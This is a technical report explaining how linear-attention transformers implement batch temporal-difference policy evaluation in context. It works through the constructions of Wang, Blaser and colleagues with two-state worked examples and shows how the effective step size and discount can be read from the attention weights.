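# Step size and discount in linear-attention transformers that evaluate policies in context

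## What does it mean to evaluate a policy in context?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Policy evaluation means estimating, for each state, how much reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. This is a prediction task. Finding a better policy is a separate problem, called control, although many control methods use such estimates.

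The most widely used method for policy evaluation is temporal-difference learning, or TD, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. A programmer normally writes TD as a loop that adjusts a short list of numbers after each observation, and has to choose the loop's step size and discount. In *Transformers Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can do the same work in a single pass, without changing its weights. The input is a record of states and rewards, and the output is a value estimate for one state. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 with "Can" added before "Learn" in its title.

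### Values, discounts and features

With the policy fixed, the actions drop out of the problem. Averaging over the policy's choices leaves a Markov reward process: a set of states, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a probability $p(s' \mid s)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s)$ for each state. "Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

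$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts about 35% as much. If a state is followed by a reward of 1 at every step forever, its value is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$. The discount is therefore as much a part of the question as of the method, because changing $\gamma$ changes the correct answer.

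Most interesting problems have too many states for a table with one value per state. The usual remedy is to describe each state by $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them, $\hat v(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. Policy evaluation then means finding a good weight vector $w$. If the features are too coarse, no choice of $w$ reproduces the true values exactly.

### Temporal-difference learning

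The simplest version of TD, TD(0), changes $w$ after each observed transition from a state $S_t$ to its successor $S_{t+1}$ with reward $R_{t+1}$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \left( R_{t+1} + \gamma w^\top \phi(S_{t+1}) - w^\top \phi(S_t) \right) \phi(S_t)$$

The bracketed term is the TD error. It compares the old estimate for $S_t$ with a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the target is higher, the update raises the estimate for $S_t$, and the step size $\alpha$ determines by how much. Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo evaluation instead waits for all the later rewards and uses their sum as the target.

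Batch TD(0) applies the same rule to a whole record of $n$ transitions at once. Writing $\phi_j$ for $\phi(S_j)$, and counting updates with $l$:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \left( R_{j+1} + \gamma w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j \right) \phi_j$$

Each update reuses the same data with the latest $w$. This is the form that matters for transformers, because they also have their whole input available at every layer.

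The step size affects how fast the estimate converges, and the discount affects the value it converges to. Suppose a process has one state that always leads back to itself, with a reward of 1 at each step and a single feature equal to 1. The batch update is then $w_{l+1} = w_l + \alpha(1 + \gamma w_l - w_l)$, which converges to $w = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from zero, 15 updates bring the estimate to about 7.9 with $\alpha = 1$ and about 5.4 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Both runs would approach 10 with more updates. Changing the discount to 0.5 changes the limit to 2.

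The same division holds in general. Collecting terms turns the batch update into

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \alpha (b - A w_l), \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \phi_j(\phi_j - \gamma \phi_{j+1})^\top, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} R_{j+1}\phi_j$$

and the updates stop changing $w$ when $Aw = b$. The discount sits inside $A$ and so helps to determine the solution. The step size does not appear in that equation at all. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe TD as an iterative solver for this linear system (they work mainly with exact expectations in place of sample averages) and the step size as a constant preconditioner. A preconditioner is a factor that multiplies both sides of a system; it affects whether and how fast an iterative solver converges but leaves the solution alone. They show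 that fitted Q-iteration, a rival method, solves the same system with a matrix in place of $\alpha$, at least when the features are linearly independent. Two algorithms can therefore agree on the final answer and take quite different routes to it.

This holds only under some conditions. Too large a step size makes the estimates diverge (in the one-state example, anything above 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$), and TD may diverge for other reasons when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The system may also have more than one solution when some features are redundant, but for data from the policy itself, *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) proves that all the solutions give the same value estimates. "Where it ends up" refers to the estimate after many updates. After 15 updates, the estimate still depends on both numbers,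 as the figures 7.9 and 5.4 show.

TD is not gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, although it looks similar. Gradient descent on the squared TD error would differentiate both estimates in the bracket, the current state's and the next state's, because both depend on $w$. TD differentiates only the current state's estimate and treats the target as a constant, so it is called a semi-gradient method. Differentiating the target as well would replace the final $\phi(S_t)$ in the update with $\phi(S_t) - \gamma\phi(S_{t+1})$, which gives a different algorithm, the residual gradient method. Earlier researchers explained how transformers learn from examples in their input by showing that the layers can carry out gradient descent on a regression problem. Because TD is not gradient descent, that explanation does not cover it without further work.

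### Learning without changing the weights

A network does in-context reinforcement learning when its performance on a new task improves as it receives more data from that task, while its weights stay fixed. These data, typically a history of states, actions and rewards, are the context. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) point to an experiment with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The best options in the test problems were the opposite of those in the training problems, so an agent that had memorised the training answers would have done badly. Performance still rose with the length of the context. They think the only plausible explanation is that some learning procedure runs inside the forward pass, the network's computation from input to output.

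How surprising this is depends on the network's initial training, or pretraining. In supervised pretraining, researchers run an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks, record its whole progress from poor early choices to good late ones, and train a network to reproduce the recorded actions. If the network then behaves like a learning algorithm, it has learned to copy one. In reinforcement pretraining there is no algorithm to copy, and the training objective rewards only good actions or, for policy evaluation, accurate predictions of value. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Linear Attention* that imitation targets already contain the update rule, so an update in the forward pass counts as emergent only under reinforcement pretraining.

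Whether a network learns to imitate TD or only to predict values makes a large difference for the step size and the discount. If it learns to imitate TD with a step size of 0.1, every training target depends on that number, whereas the targets for value prediction aren't produced by any particular in-context step size.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues also used TD to pretrain their transformers on many randomly generated tasks. This outer TD changes the network's weights during training, at a pace set by a learning rate. This report is about the inner TD, which runs inside the trained network and changes only the value estimate that passes from layer to layer. "Step size" will always mean the step size of this inner update.

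### Linear attention and the prompt matrix

A transformer is a stack of layers, and the central operation in each layer is attention. The input is a matrix. Attention computes a score for every pair of columns and uses the scores to decide how much of each column's content to add to each of the others. In a standard transformer a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores, which makes the mathematics far more tractable. (The layer is still not a linear function of its input, because the input enters the formula three times.)

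For policy evaluation, Wang, Blaser and colleagues arrange the record of transitions in a prompt matrix:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \phi_1 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_q \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \gamma\phi_2 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & R_2 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each of the first $n$ columns holds one transition: the features of a state, the features of its successor multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward. The last column, the query, holds the features $\phi_q$ of the state whose value we want, with zeros below them. With $d$ features per state, the matrix has $2d+1$ rows and $n+1$ columns.

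Layer $l$ has two weight matrices, both square with $2d+1$ rows, and turns $Z_l$ into

$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \frac{1}{n} P_l Z_l M \left( Z_l^\top Q_l Z_l \right)$$

The score matrix $Q_l$ does the comparing: for columns $z_j$ and $z_i$ the score is $z_j^\top Q_l z_i$. It stands for the product of the "key" and "query" matrices of ordinary attention. The value matrix $P_l$ determines what a column contributes once it has a score. The mask $M$ is an identity matrix whose last diagonal entry is 0 instead of 1, and it sets the query apart from the data. Its effect is easiest to see one column at a time. Layer $l$ adds to column $i$ the quantity

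$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( z_j^\top Q_l z_i \right) P_l z_j$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ transitions only. The query column receives information from the transitions and passes none back, which is sensible, since it has no reward or successor to report.

The formula is a residual update because the layer adds its result to $Z_l$, so any entries the layer doesn't change carry over to the next one. A network with $L$ layers outputs a single number, the bottom-right entry of $Z_L$ with its sign reversed by convention. That entry starts at 0, so the network's first value estimate is also 0. Wang, Chandra and Zhang use the same notation but drop the factor $1/n$, which matters when comparing the size of updates across the two papers.

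### One network, 300 tasks

The observation that starts the inquiry is an experiment in which Wang, Blaser and colleagues gave one 15-layer transformer 300 randomly generated policy evaluation tasks. Every task had its own transition probabilities, rewards, policy and features. The number of states ranged from five to ten, each state had five features (so that $P$ and $Q$ were 11-by-11 matrices), and the discount was always 0.9. The researchers generated the rewards in such a way that some weight vector fitted the true values perfectly, which put the lowest possible error at zero. They measured the error as

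$$\sum_s \mu(s)\left(\hat v(s) - v(s)\right)^2$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the process spends in state $s$ in the long run. Averaged over the 300 tasks, this error fell as the context grew longer.

The weights were identical throughout and could hardly have stored 300 different value functions. In-context TD also explains the improvement with context, which stored answers would not. The depth of the network fixes the number of updates at 15, while the length of the context sets how many transitions each update averages over, so a longer context brings $A$ and $b$ closer to their true values. A longer context does not add updates, so any error caused by having too few will remain however much data the prompt contains.

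Wang, Blaser and colleagues set this network's weights by hand, filling in $P$ and $Q$ from the formula in their proof and choosing a step size for each layer. Their paper describes this construction explicitly, and the trained networks in its main experiment have three layers, although a later sentence attributes this network to pretraining. Xie and colleagues repeated the demonstration with softmax attention, also using 15 layers and 300 tasks. They state that they constructed the parameters manually, and their error also fell with longer contexts.

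The experiment therefore shows that a fixed set of weights can evaluate many policies from context, but it isn't evidence that training would produce such weights. The network's step size and discount are known because the people who built it chose them. A trained network comes with only its weights and a prompt format. If it runs TD, where are its step size and discount, and did training put them there?

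## How does one attention layer carry out a TD update?

### From regression to a moving target

The construction grew out of earlier work on linear regression, where the prompt contains vectors $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and the network has to predict the label of one more vector. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit weights with which a single layer of linear attention takes one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error.

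A gradient step changes the weights $w$ of the linear model, whereas an attention layer has fixed weights and changes the columns of its input. The layer can still reproduce the effect of the step because the squared error depends only on the differences $y_i - w^\top x_i$. Moving $w$ by $\Delta w$ therefore has the same effect on the error as keeping $w$ fixed and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label $y_i$, and the layer does this subtraction. If the model starts at $w = 0$, each label turns into a residual, the part of the label that the model does not yet explain. The column for the new vector has a 0 in place of a label, and the same subtraction turns that 0 into minus the model's prediction, which is why the sign of the network's output is reversed.

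Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single-layer networks on random regression tasks and, after correcting for scale, found that the trained weights matched the construction. Six months later, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) described the layer by the two matrices $P$ and $Q$. In its construction, $P$ has a single 1 in its bottom-right corner, $Q$ has a block $-A_l$ in its upper left, and all other entries are zero. The paper proves that with these weights, $L$ layers perform $L$ steps of gradient descent, with $A_l$ multiplying the gradient at layer $l$. The TD paper, which shares an author with this one (Hadi Daneshmand), reuses its mask, its factor $1/n$ and its output convention.

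In regression the label is a fixed number, whereas the TD target $R_{j+1} + \gamma w^\top \phi_{j+1}$ contains the current estimate and changes whenever $w$ does. If we gave regression layers the rewards as labels, each layer would subtract $\Delta w^\top \phi_j$ from the label of transition $j$ and add nothing for the next state, so a deep stack of them would learn to predict only the next reward. In each data column, a TD layer must subtract $\Delta w^\top \phi_j$ because the current state's estimate has changed, and add $\gamma \Delta w^\top \phi_{j+1}$ because the target has changed too. The direction in which $w$ moves must still involve only $\phi_j$; otherwise the algorithm would not be TD.

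### The weights

The prompt matrix contains the data needed for the extra correction, because the column $z_j$ for transition $j$ includes $\gamma \phi_{j+1}$ as well as $\phi_j$ and the reward. The query column has only zeros below $\phi_q$.

For this prompt, Wang, Blaser and colleagues set the weights of layer $l$ to

$$P_l = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q_l = \begin{bmatrix} -C_l^\top & C_l^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

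The blocks follow the three parts of a prompt column, with $d$, $d$ and 1 rows. Each 0 stands for a block of zeros, and $C_l$ is any $d \times d$ matrix. Their Theorem 1 states that after $l$ layers the bottom-right entry of $Z_l$ equals $-w_l^\top \phi_q$, where $w_l$ starts at zero and changes from layer to layer by

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + C_l \, (b - A w_l)$$

As in the batch update, $b - A w_l$ is the average over the prompt of each TD error times the current state's features.

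If $C_l$ is a number $\alpha_l$ times the identity matrix, the update is exactly batch TD(0). Any other $C_l$ gives preconditioned TD, in which a matrix replaces the step size.

The TD weights differ from the regression weights only in their larger dimensions and in the second block of the top row of $Q_l$, which is $+C_l^\top$. When $\gamma = 0$, this block multiplies only zeros in the prompt, so the theorem reduces to the regression result with rewards as labels.

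To see what the block does, multiply out the score between two columns:

$$z_j^\top Q_l z_i = (C_l \phi_j)^\top \left( \gamma \phi_{i+1} - \phi_i \right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the column that sends information and $z_i$ is the column that receives it. The score depends on the sender only through the features of its current state, but on the receiver through the features of both its current state and its successor, with opposite signs. TD requires this asymmetry. When the receiver is the query, the successor block is zero and the score is $-(C_l \phi_j)^\top \phi_q$.

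### Why the layers follow TD

The proof is by induction over layers. The only nonzero entry of $P_l$ is in its bottom-right corner, so the layer can change only the bottom row of the matrix, whatever the scores are. The feature rows stay as they were in the prompt.

Let $y_l^{(j)}$ be the bottom entry of data column $j$ after $l$ layers, and $y_l^{(q)}$ the bottom entry of the query column. The claim is that at every depth there is a vector $w_l$ for which

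$$y_l^{(j)} = R_{j+1} + \gamma w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j, \qquad y_l^{(q)} = -w_l^\top \phi_q$$

The last entry of each data column is the current TD error of its transition, and the last entry of the query column is the negative of the current value estimate.

The claim holds before the first layer with $w_0 = 0$. The TD error of each transition then equals its reward, which is what the prompt has in that position, and the query entry is 0.

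Now suppose the claim holds after $l$ layers. Multiplying a data column by $P_l$ leaves only its bottom entry, the TD error. The next layer therefore adds to the bottom entry of column $i$ a sum of TD errors, each multiplied by its score:

$$y_{l+1}^{(i)} = y_l^{(i)} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} y_l^{(j)} \, (C_l \phi_j)^\top \left( \gamma \phi_{i+1} - \phi_i \right)$$

The factor in the last bracket doesn't depend on $j$, so it can come out of the sum, which leaves the vector $\frac{1}{n} C_l \sum_j y_l^{(j)} \phi_j$. Since $y_l^{(j)}$ is the TD error, this vector is the change that a preconditioned TD update makes to $w_l$. We call this vector $\Delta w$ and define $w_{l+1} = w_l + \Delta w$. The layer adds $\gamma \Delta w^\top \phi_{i+1} - \Delta w^\top \phi_i$ to the entry of column $i$, which turns the TD error under $w_l$ into the TD error under $w_{l+1}$. In the query column it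 adds $-\Delta w^\top \phi_q$, which turns $-w_l^\top \phi_q$ into $-w_{l+1}^\top \phi_q$. So the claim also holds after $l+1$ layers.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues arrange the same algebra differently, writing the bottom row as a sum over all earlier layers. They collect the sum into a vector of length $2d$ and show that its lower half is always zero. The upper half is $w_l$. They also checked the result numerically.

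This network stores the TD errors and one value estimate, whereas an ordinary TD program stores the value weights $w$ and computes TD errors from them. The vector $w_l$ only describes how the network's stored quantities change. It does not appear among the activations, but one could recover it by running the same context with different query states.

The proof of Theorem 1 also works for any collection of transitions, in any order, whether or not they come from one trajectory. But each column must already contain a state, its discounted successor and the reward between them, so whoever writes the prompt has to do that pairing. For regression, von Oswald and colleagues studied a more natural input, with vectors and labels in separate columns. They proved that an extra attention layer can copy each label next to its vector. In their experiments, trained networks learned to do this only when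 the first layer used softmax.

### Two states by hand

A small example has two states, A and B. State A always leads to B with reward 0, and B always leads back to A with reward 1. The discount is 0.9. The features are one-hot, meaning each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the two entries of $w$ are the value estimates for A and B. The true values satisfy $v(A) = 0.9\,v(B)$ and $v(B) = 1 + 0.9\,v(A)$, which gives about 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B.

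With one column for each transition and A as the query, the prompt is

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

With $C_l = I$ in every layer, the scores are the same at every depth because the feature rows never change. Each data column has a score of $-1$ with itself and 0.9 with the other data column. The query has a score of $-1$ with the column for A and 0 with the column for B.

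In the first layer, the column for A→B starts at 0 and receives half of $0.9 \times 1$, which makes 0.45. The column for B→A starts at 1 and receives half of $-1 \times 1$, which makes 0.5. The query receives half of $-1 \times 0$, so it stays at 0. Further layers repeat the same arithmetic on the new bottom row:

| Layers | TD error, A→B | TD error, B→A | Query entry | Weights for (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
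| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.453 | −0.225 | (0.225, 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.429 | −0.45 | (0.45, 0.976) |

The estimate for A is still zero after one layer, because leaving A earns no reward. It rises only in the second layer, when A's target includes B's updated estimate. In general, with one-hot features and $C_l$ a multiple of the identity, each layer carries reward information back one transition, so a three-layer network can account for only the next three rewards.

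After three layers the estimates are also far too low. The difference between them is nearly right from the start (0.5 after one layer, against a true difference of 0.526), but their sum rises slowly. The true values add up to 10, and each layer closes only 5% of the remaining gap. After 15 layers the weights are about (2.42, 2.95), and the sum takes 90 layers to come within 1% of its true value. All of this error comes from having too few layers. A longer prompt that repeated the same two columns would leave every average unchanged, because the transitions are deterministic and those columns already describe the process completely.

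A different $C_l$ can speed things up. With $C_l = 2I$ the gap shrinks by 10% per layer, and 15 layers reach about (3.65, 4.29). There is even a matrix that gives the exact answer in a single layer:

$$C_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 10.53 & 9.47 \\ 9.47 & 10.53 \end{bmatrix}$$

This is the inverse of the matrix $A$ in the TD equation $Aw = b$, so choosing it amounts to solving the task in advance. A network that evaluates many different processes with the same weights can build in only what those processes have in common. In regression, building in shared structure can be quite useful. Ahn and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed inputs and a long prompt, the best single layer uses a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is the same for all tasks in their setting. In TD, the matrix to invert also depends on the transition probabilities, which differ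 from task to task.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that the output converges to the true value as the number of layers goes to infinity, using one-hot features, a prompt with one column for every state, and expected successor features in place of sampled ones. Because they leave out the factor $1/n$ and set $C_l = I$, each layer replaces $w$ with $r + \gamma T w$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards and $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a network may need more than 40 layers to remove 99% of it. The result assumes that the prompt contains the true transition probabilities, which an agent learning from experience would not have.

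### Reusing one layer

A single layer can make the extra updates if it is applied repeatedly. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) do this with a linear-attention layer. After each pass, they append the result to the prompt as a new column, and the next pass starts from that result. They call this chain of thought, by analogy with language models that write down intermediate steps before answering.

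Their prompt has $d$ additional rows, which hold the current weight vector $w_k$ in the last column, so here $w$ does appear explicitly. The matrices also have different jobs. The score between a data column and the last column works out as

$$R_{j+1} + \gamma w_k^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_k^\top \phi_j$$

which is the TD error, and the value matrix contributes $\alpha \phi_j$, the direction of the update. In the layered construction the score compares features and the value matrix carries the TD error. Both networks compute the same sequence of batch TD(0) updates from entirely different matrices, so it isn't possible to say what "the TD weights" look like without specifying the prompt format.

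Xie and colleagues proved that, for data from a single sampled trajectory and a small enough step size, the error shrinks geometrically with the number of passes, down to a floor that depends on the context length. They measure error by how far $w_k$ is from satisfying the TD equation under the true transition probabilities. The floor exists because the averages in the prompt differ from their true values.

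### Why a single layer is a special case

A network with only one layer, used once, makes a single update from $w_0 = 0$. All value estimates are zero at that point, so the TD error of each transition is its reward, and the update is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{n} C_0 \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} R_{j+1} \phi_j$$

The first layer does not bootstrap, because there is no earlier estimate to build on. The formula also no longer contains the discount, so in the two-state example the first layer gives (0, 0.5) for any $\gamma$.

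The $+C_0^\top$ block of $Q_0$, which made the difference between regression and TD, has no effect on a one-layer network's output. It multiplies the successor features of the receiving column, which are zero in the query column. In the data columns it changes the bottom entries, but only a second layer would use them. Corollary 1 of Wang, Blaser and colleagues sets the block to zero and obtains the same output, and any other matrix in its place would also give that output. With four features, only 45 of the 162 entries in $P_0$ and $Q_0$ can affect the output of a one-layer network.

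This computation is correctly called TD, but the same formula also describes one gradient step, starting from zero, towards predicting the next reward, which is the regression construction again. If a trained one-layer network had the weights of Corollary 1, nobody could tell from those weights whether it would perform TD with more layers. TD and regression could first be told apart at the second update, when the TD targets start to include the value of the next state.

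### Other algorithms from nearby weights

From the second layer on, the blocks of $Q$ determine which algorithm the network runs. The clearest case is the residual gradient method, which moves $w$ in the direction $\phi_j - \gamma \phi_{j+1}$ instead of $\phi_j$. Wang, Blaser and colleagues obtain it by filling in the second row of blocks, which is zero for TD:

$$Q_l^{\text{RG}} = \begin{bmatrix} -C_l^\top & C_l^\top & 0 \\ C_l^\top & -C_l^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

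The value matrix $P_l$ stays the same. The score becomes

$$z_j^\top Q_l^{\text{RG}} z_i = \left( C_l (\phi_j - \gamma \phi_{j+1}) \right)^\top \left( \gamma \phi_{i+1} - \phi_i \right)$$

Only the sending column's half of the attention score has changed. The same induction works with $\phi_j - \gamma\phi_{j+1}$ in place of $\phi_j$ wherever the update direction appears, and the last entry of each data column is still a TD error.

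In the two-state example, again with $C_l = I$, the first residual-gradient layer gives weights of (−0.45, 0.5), against (0, 0.5) for TD. The estimate for A goes negative because the method reduces the error on the transition from B to A both by raising the estimate for B and by lowering the target. The residual-gradient method is also much slower. After 15 layers its two estimates add up to about 0.72, compared with 5.37 for TD and a true total of 10. Both methods would eventually reach the true values here. When transitions are random, they generally settle on different answers, because the version these weights implement uses the same sampled successor in the target and in the update direction, which biases the result (the double-sampling problem).

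TD and the residual gradient method are therefore easy to tell apart in the weights of a network with at least two layers. The second row of blocks in $Q$ is zero for TD and repeats the first row with opposite signs for the residual gradient. Multiplying the residual gradient's second row by a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 gives an update partway between the two methods, in the direction $\phi_j - \kappa\gamma\phi_{j+1}$. The architecture can represent all of these updates equally well, so if training regularly produces one of them, the cause must be something in the training.

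Changing the mask $M$ gives TD($\lambda$), a version of TD in which each TD error also adjusts the estimates of states visited earlier, by an amount that shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each step back in time. Wang, Blaser and colleagues put powers of $\lambda$ below the diagonal of the mask and keep the same $P_l$ and $Q_l$ as for TD(0). The order of the columns now matters, because the mask depends on the order in which states were visited. $\lambda$ is part of the fixed architecture, so training the weights would not change it.

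Average-reward TD drops the discount and measures how much better or worse a state's rewards are than the long-run average, so it has to track both the average reward and the value estimates. The construction uses two attention heads and an extra row of the prompt as memory. One head subtracts the running average reward from each reward, and the other carries the value estimates forward.

Later papers extend the approach to softmax attention and to control. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie and colleagues build a two-headed softmax layer that performs a weighted form of TD. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) gives a two-layer construction for Q-learning, a control method whose target uses the value of the best next action. The network averages over the possible next actions with softmax weights, and the update converges to ordinary Q-learning as the softmax becomes sharper.

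## Where are the step size and the discount?

In Theorem 1, the corner entry of $P$ is 1, and the two active blocks of $Q$ contain the same matrix $C_l$ with opposite signs. Training could easily produce this pattern with different numbers. The network would then still run TD, but with a different step size and perhaps a different discount.

### Reading the two numbers from the weights

Let the corner entry of $P$ be $\eta$, and let the active blocks of $Q$ be $-c$ and $k$ times the identity matrix:

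$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \eta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} -cI & kI & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The prompt stays as it was, with the successor features already multiplied by $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues state their theorem for $\eta = 1$ and $k = c$. The general case is a short derivation from it. The score between a sending column $z_j$ and a receiving column $z_i$ is now

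$$z_j^\top Q z_i = \phi_j^\top (k\gamma\phi_{i+1} - c\phi_i) = c\,\phi_j^\top \left( \tfrac{k}{c}\gamma\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i \right)$$

The bracket on the right is what the original weights would produce if the prompt contained $\frac{k}{c}\gamma\phi_{i+1}$ in place of $\gamma\phi_{i+1}$. The proof of Theorem 1 allows any vectors in those rows of the data columns, so it still applies. The factor $c$ in front combines with the $\eta$ by which $P$ multiplies each TD error. Each layer therefore performs

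$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\eta c}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left( R_{j+1} + \gamma\tfrac{k}{c}\, w_l^\top\phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top\phi_j \right)\phi_j$$

This is batch TD(0) with an effective step size and an effective discount of

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \eta c, \qquad \gamma_{\text{eff}} = \gamma\,\frac{k}{c}$$

The derivation needs $c$ to be nonzero and the ratio $k/c$ to be the same in every layer. The layers of a looped transformer all share one set of weights, so the ratio is automatically the same.

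The two-state chain from the previous section shows what the formulas mean in practice. (State A leads to B with reward 0, B leads back to A with reward 1, and the prompt uses $\gamma = 0.9$.)

| $\eta$ | $c$ | $k$ | Step size | Discount | Estimates for (A, B) after 15 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | (2.42, 2.95) | (4.74, 5.26) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | (2.42, 2.95) | (4.74, 5.26) |
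| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | (1.32, 1.84) | (4.74, 5.26) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | (3.65, 4.29) | (4.74, 5.26) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | (0.56, 1.25) | (0.56, 1.25) |

Halving $k$ gives an effective discount of 0.45. The estimates then converge to the solution of $v(A) = 0.45\,v(B)$ and $v(B) = 1 + 0.45\,v(A)$, which is about (0.56, 1.25). They nearly reach it within 15 layers, because a smaller discount makes them converge faster on this chain, but these are the values for the wrong discount. With the original weights, the estimates are still far from the correct values after 15 layers.

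### The step size is a product across two matrices

The first two rows of the table describe the same network. Multiplying $P$ by any nonzero number and dividing $Q$ by it changes every weight that matters but not the output for any prompt, because the two matrices enter the layer only as a product. This rescaling ambiguity means that an $\eta$ of 2 alone is compatible with any step size, as is a $c$ of 0.5, so one has to multiply the two to find it.

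The sign is also ambiguous, because negating both matrices gives the same transformer. Wang and colleagues found that training sometimes ended at the negated matrices, and in those cases they flipped both signs before plotting.

They also divided each matrix by its own largest absolute entry, so that all plotted values lie between −1 and 1. This goes beyond the rescaling ambiguity, because dividing $P$ and $Q$ by unrelated numbers changes their product and therefore the step size. A network with $\eta = c = k = 1$ has a step size of 1, and one with $\eta = c = k = 0.5$ has a step size of 0.25, but their plots are identical after this normalisation. Wang and colleagues argue that a trained transformer may run TD with an arbitrary learning rate, and that it is still TD if the weights differ from the construction by a scaling factor. That is a good reason if the question is which algorithm the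 network runs, but it also means that the plotted matrices contain no information about the step size. Recovering it would require the raw weights, or at least the two divisors.

### The discount is a ratio inside one matrix

Rescaling $Q$ or normalising it for plotting changes $k$ and $c$ by the same factor, so $k/c$ stays the same. A reader can therefore get the ratio from a plot of $Q$, but needs to know the $\gamma$ in the prompt to convert it to a discount.

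In the original construction the ratio is 1, so the weights contribute nothing to the discount. It comes entirely from the prompt, which contains the successor features already multiplied by 0.9. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the agent must also be given the discount factor. If the prompt contained $0.6\,\phi_{j+1}$ instead, the same network would evaluate the same policy at a discount of 0.6. For average-reward TD, which has no discount, they keep the same two blocks in $Q$ and leave the successor features in the prompt unscaled.

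The discount could also be in the weights. If the prompt contains unscaled successor features, setting $k = 0.9c$ gives a discount of 0.9 and exactly the same outputs as the original construction. Changing the discount would then require changing the weights instead of the prompt.

Nothing in the architecture keeps the ratio near 1 or the effective discount below 1. Doubling $k$ in the two-state chain gives an effective discount of 1.8, and the sum of the two estimates then grows by more than 40% per layer. Small mismatches also matter when the discount is close to 1. If $c$ is 5% smaller than $k$, the effective discount rises from 0.9 to about 0.947, and the two limits add up to 19 instead of 10. If $c$ is 10% smaller, the effective discount reaches 1 and there is no limit.

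A shallow network hardly shows this. After three layers with a step size of 1, the estimates add up to 1.43 at a discount of 0.9 and 1.46 at 0.947. So the blocks of a trained three-layer network can look equal to within a few per cent, and its predictions can be nearly right. The algorithm in its weights would still converge to quite different values if it ran for longer.

When every layer has its own weights, the ratio can differ between layers. Write $\kappa_m = k_m/c_m$ for the ratio in layer $m$ and $\Delta w_m$ for the change that this layer makes to $w$. Repeating the induction from the previous section gives the bottom entry of data column $j$ after $l$ layers:

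$$R_{j+1} + \gamma\sum_{m<l}\kappa_m\,\Delta w_m^\top\phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top\phi_j$$

Each change keeps the discount of the layer that made it, however many layers follow, so the computation differs from TD with a single discount and even from TD with a discount that changes from one update to the next. In the last layer, $k$ doesn't affect the output, for the same reason that it doesn't in a one-layer network. Wang and colleagues trained three-layer networks with separate weights and observed that the diagonal of this block faded in the deeper layers. This fading has no effect on the output in the last layer, but in the middle layer it lowers the discount on one of the changes.

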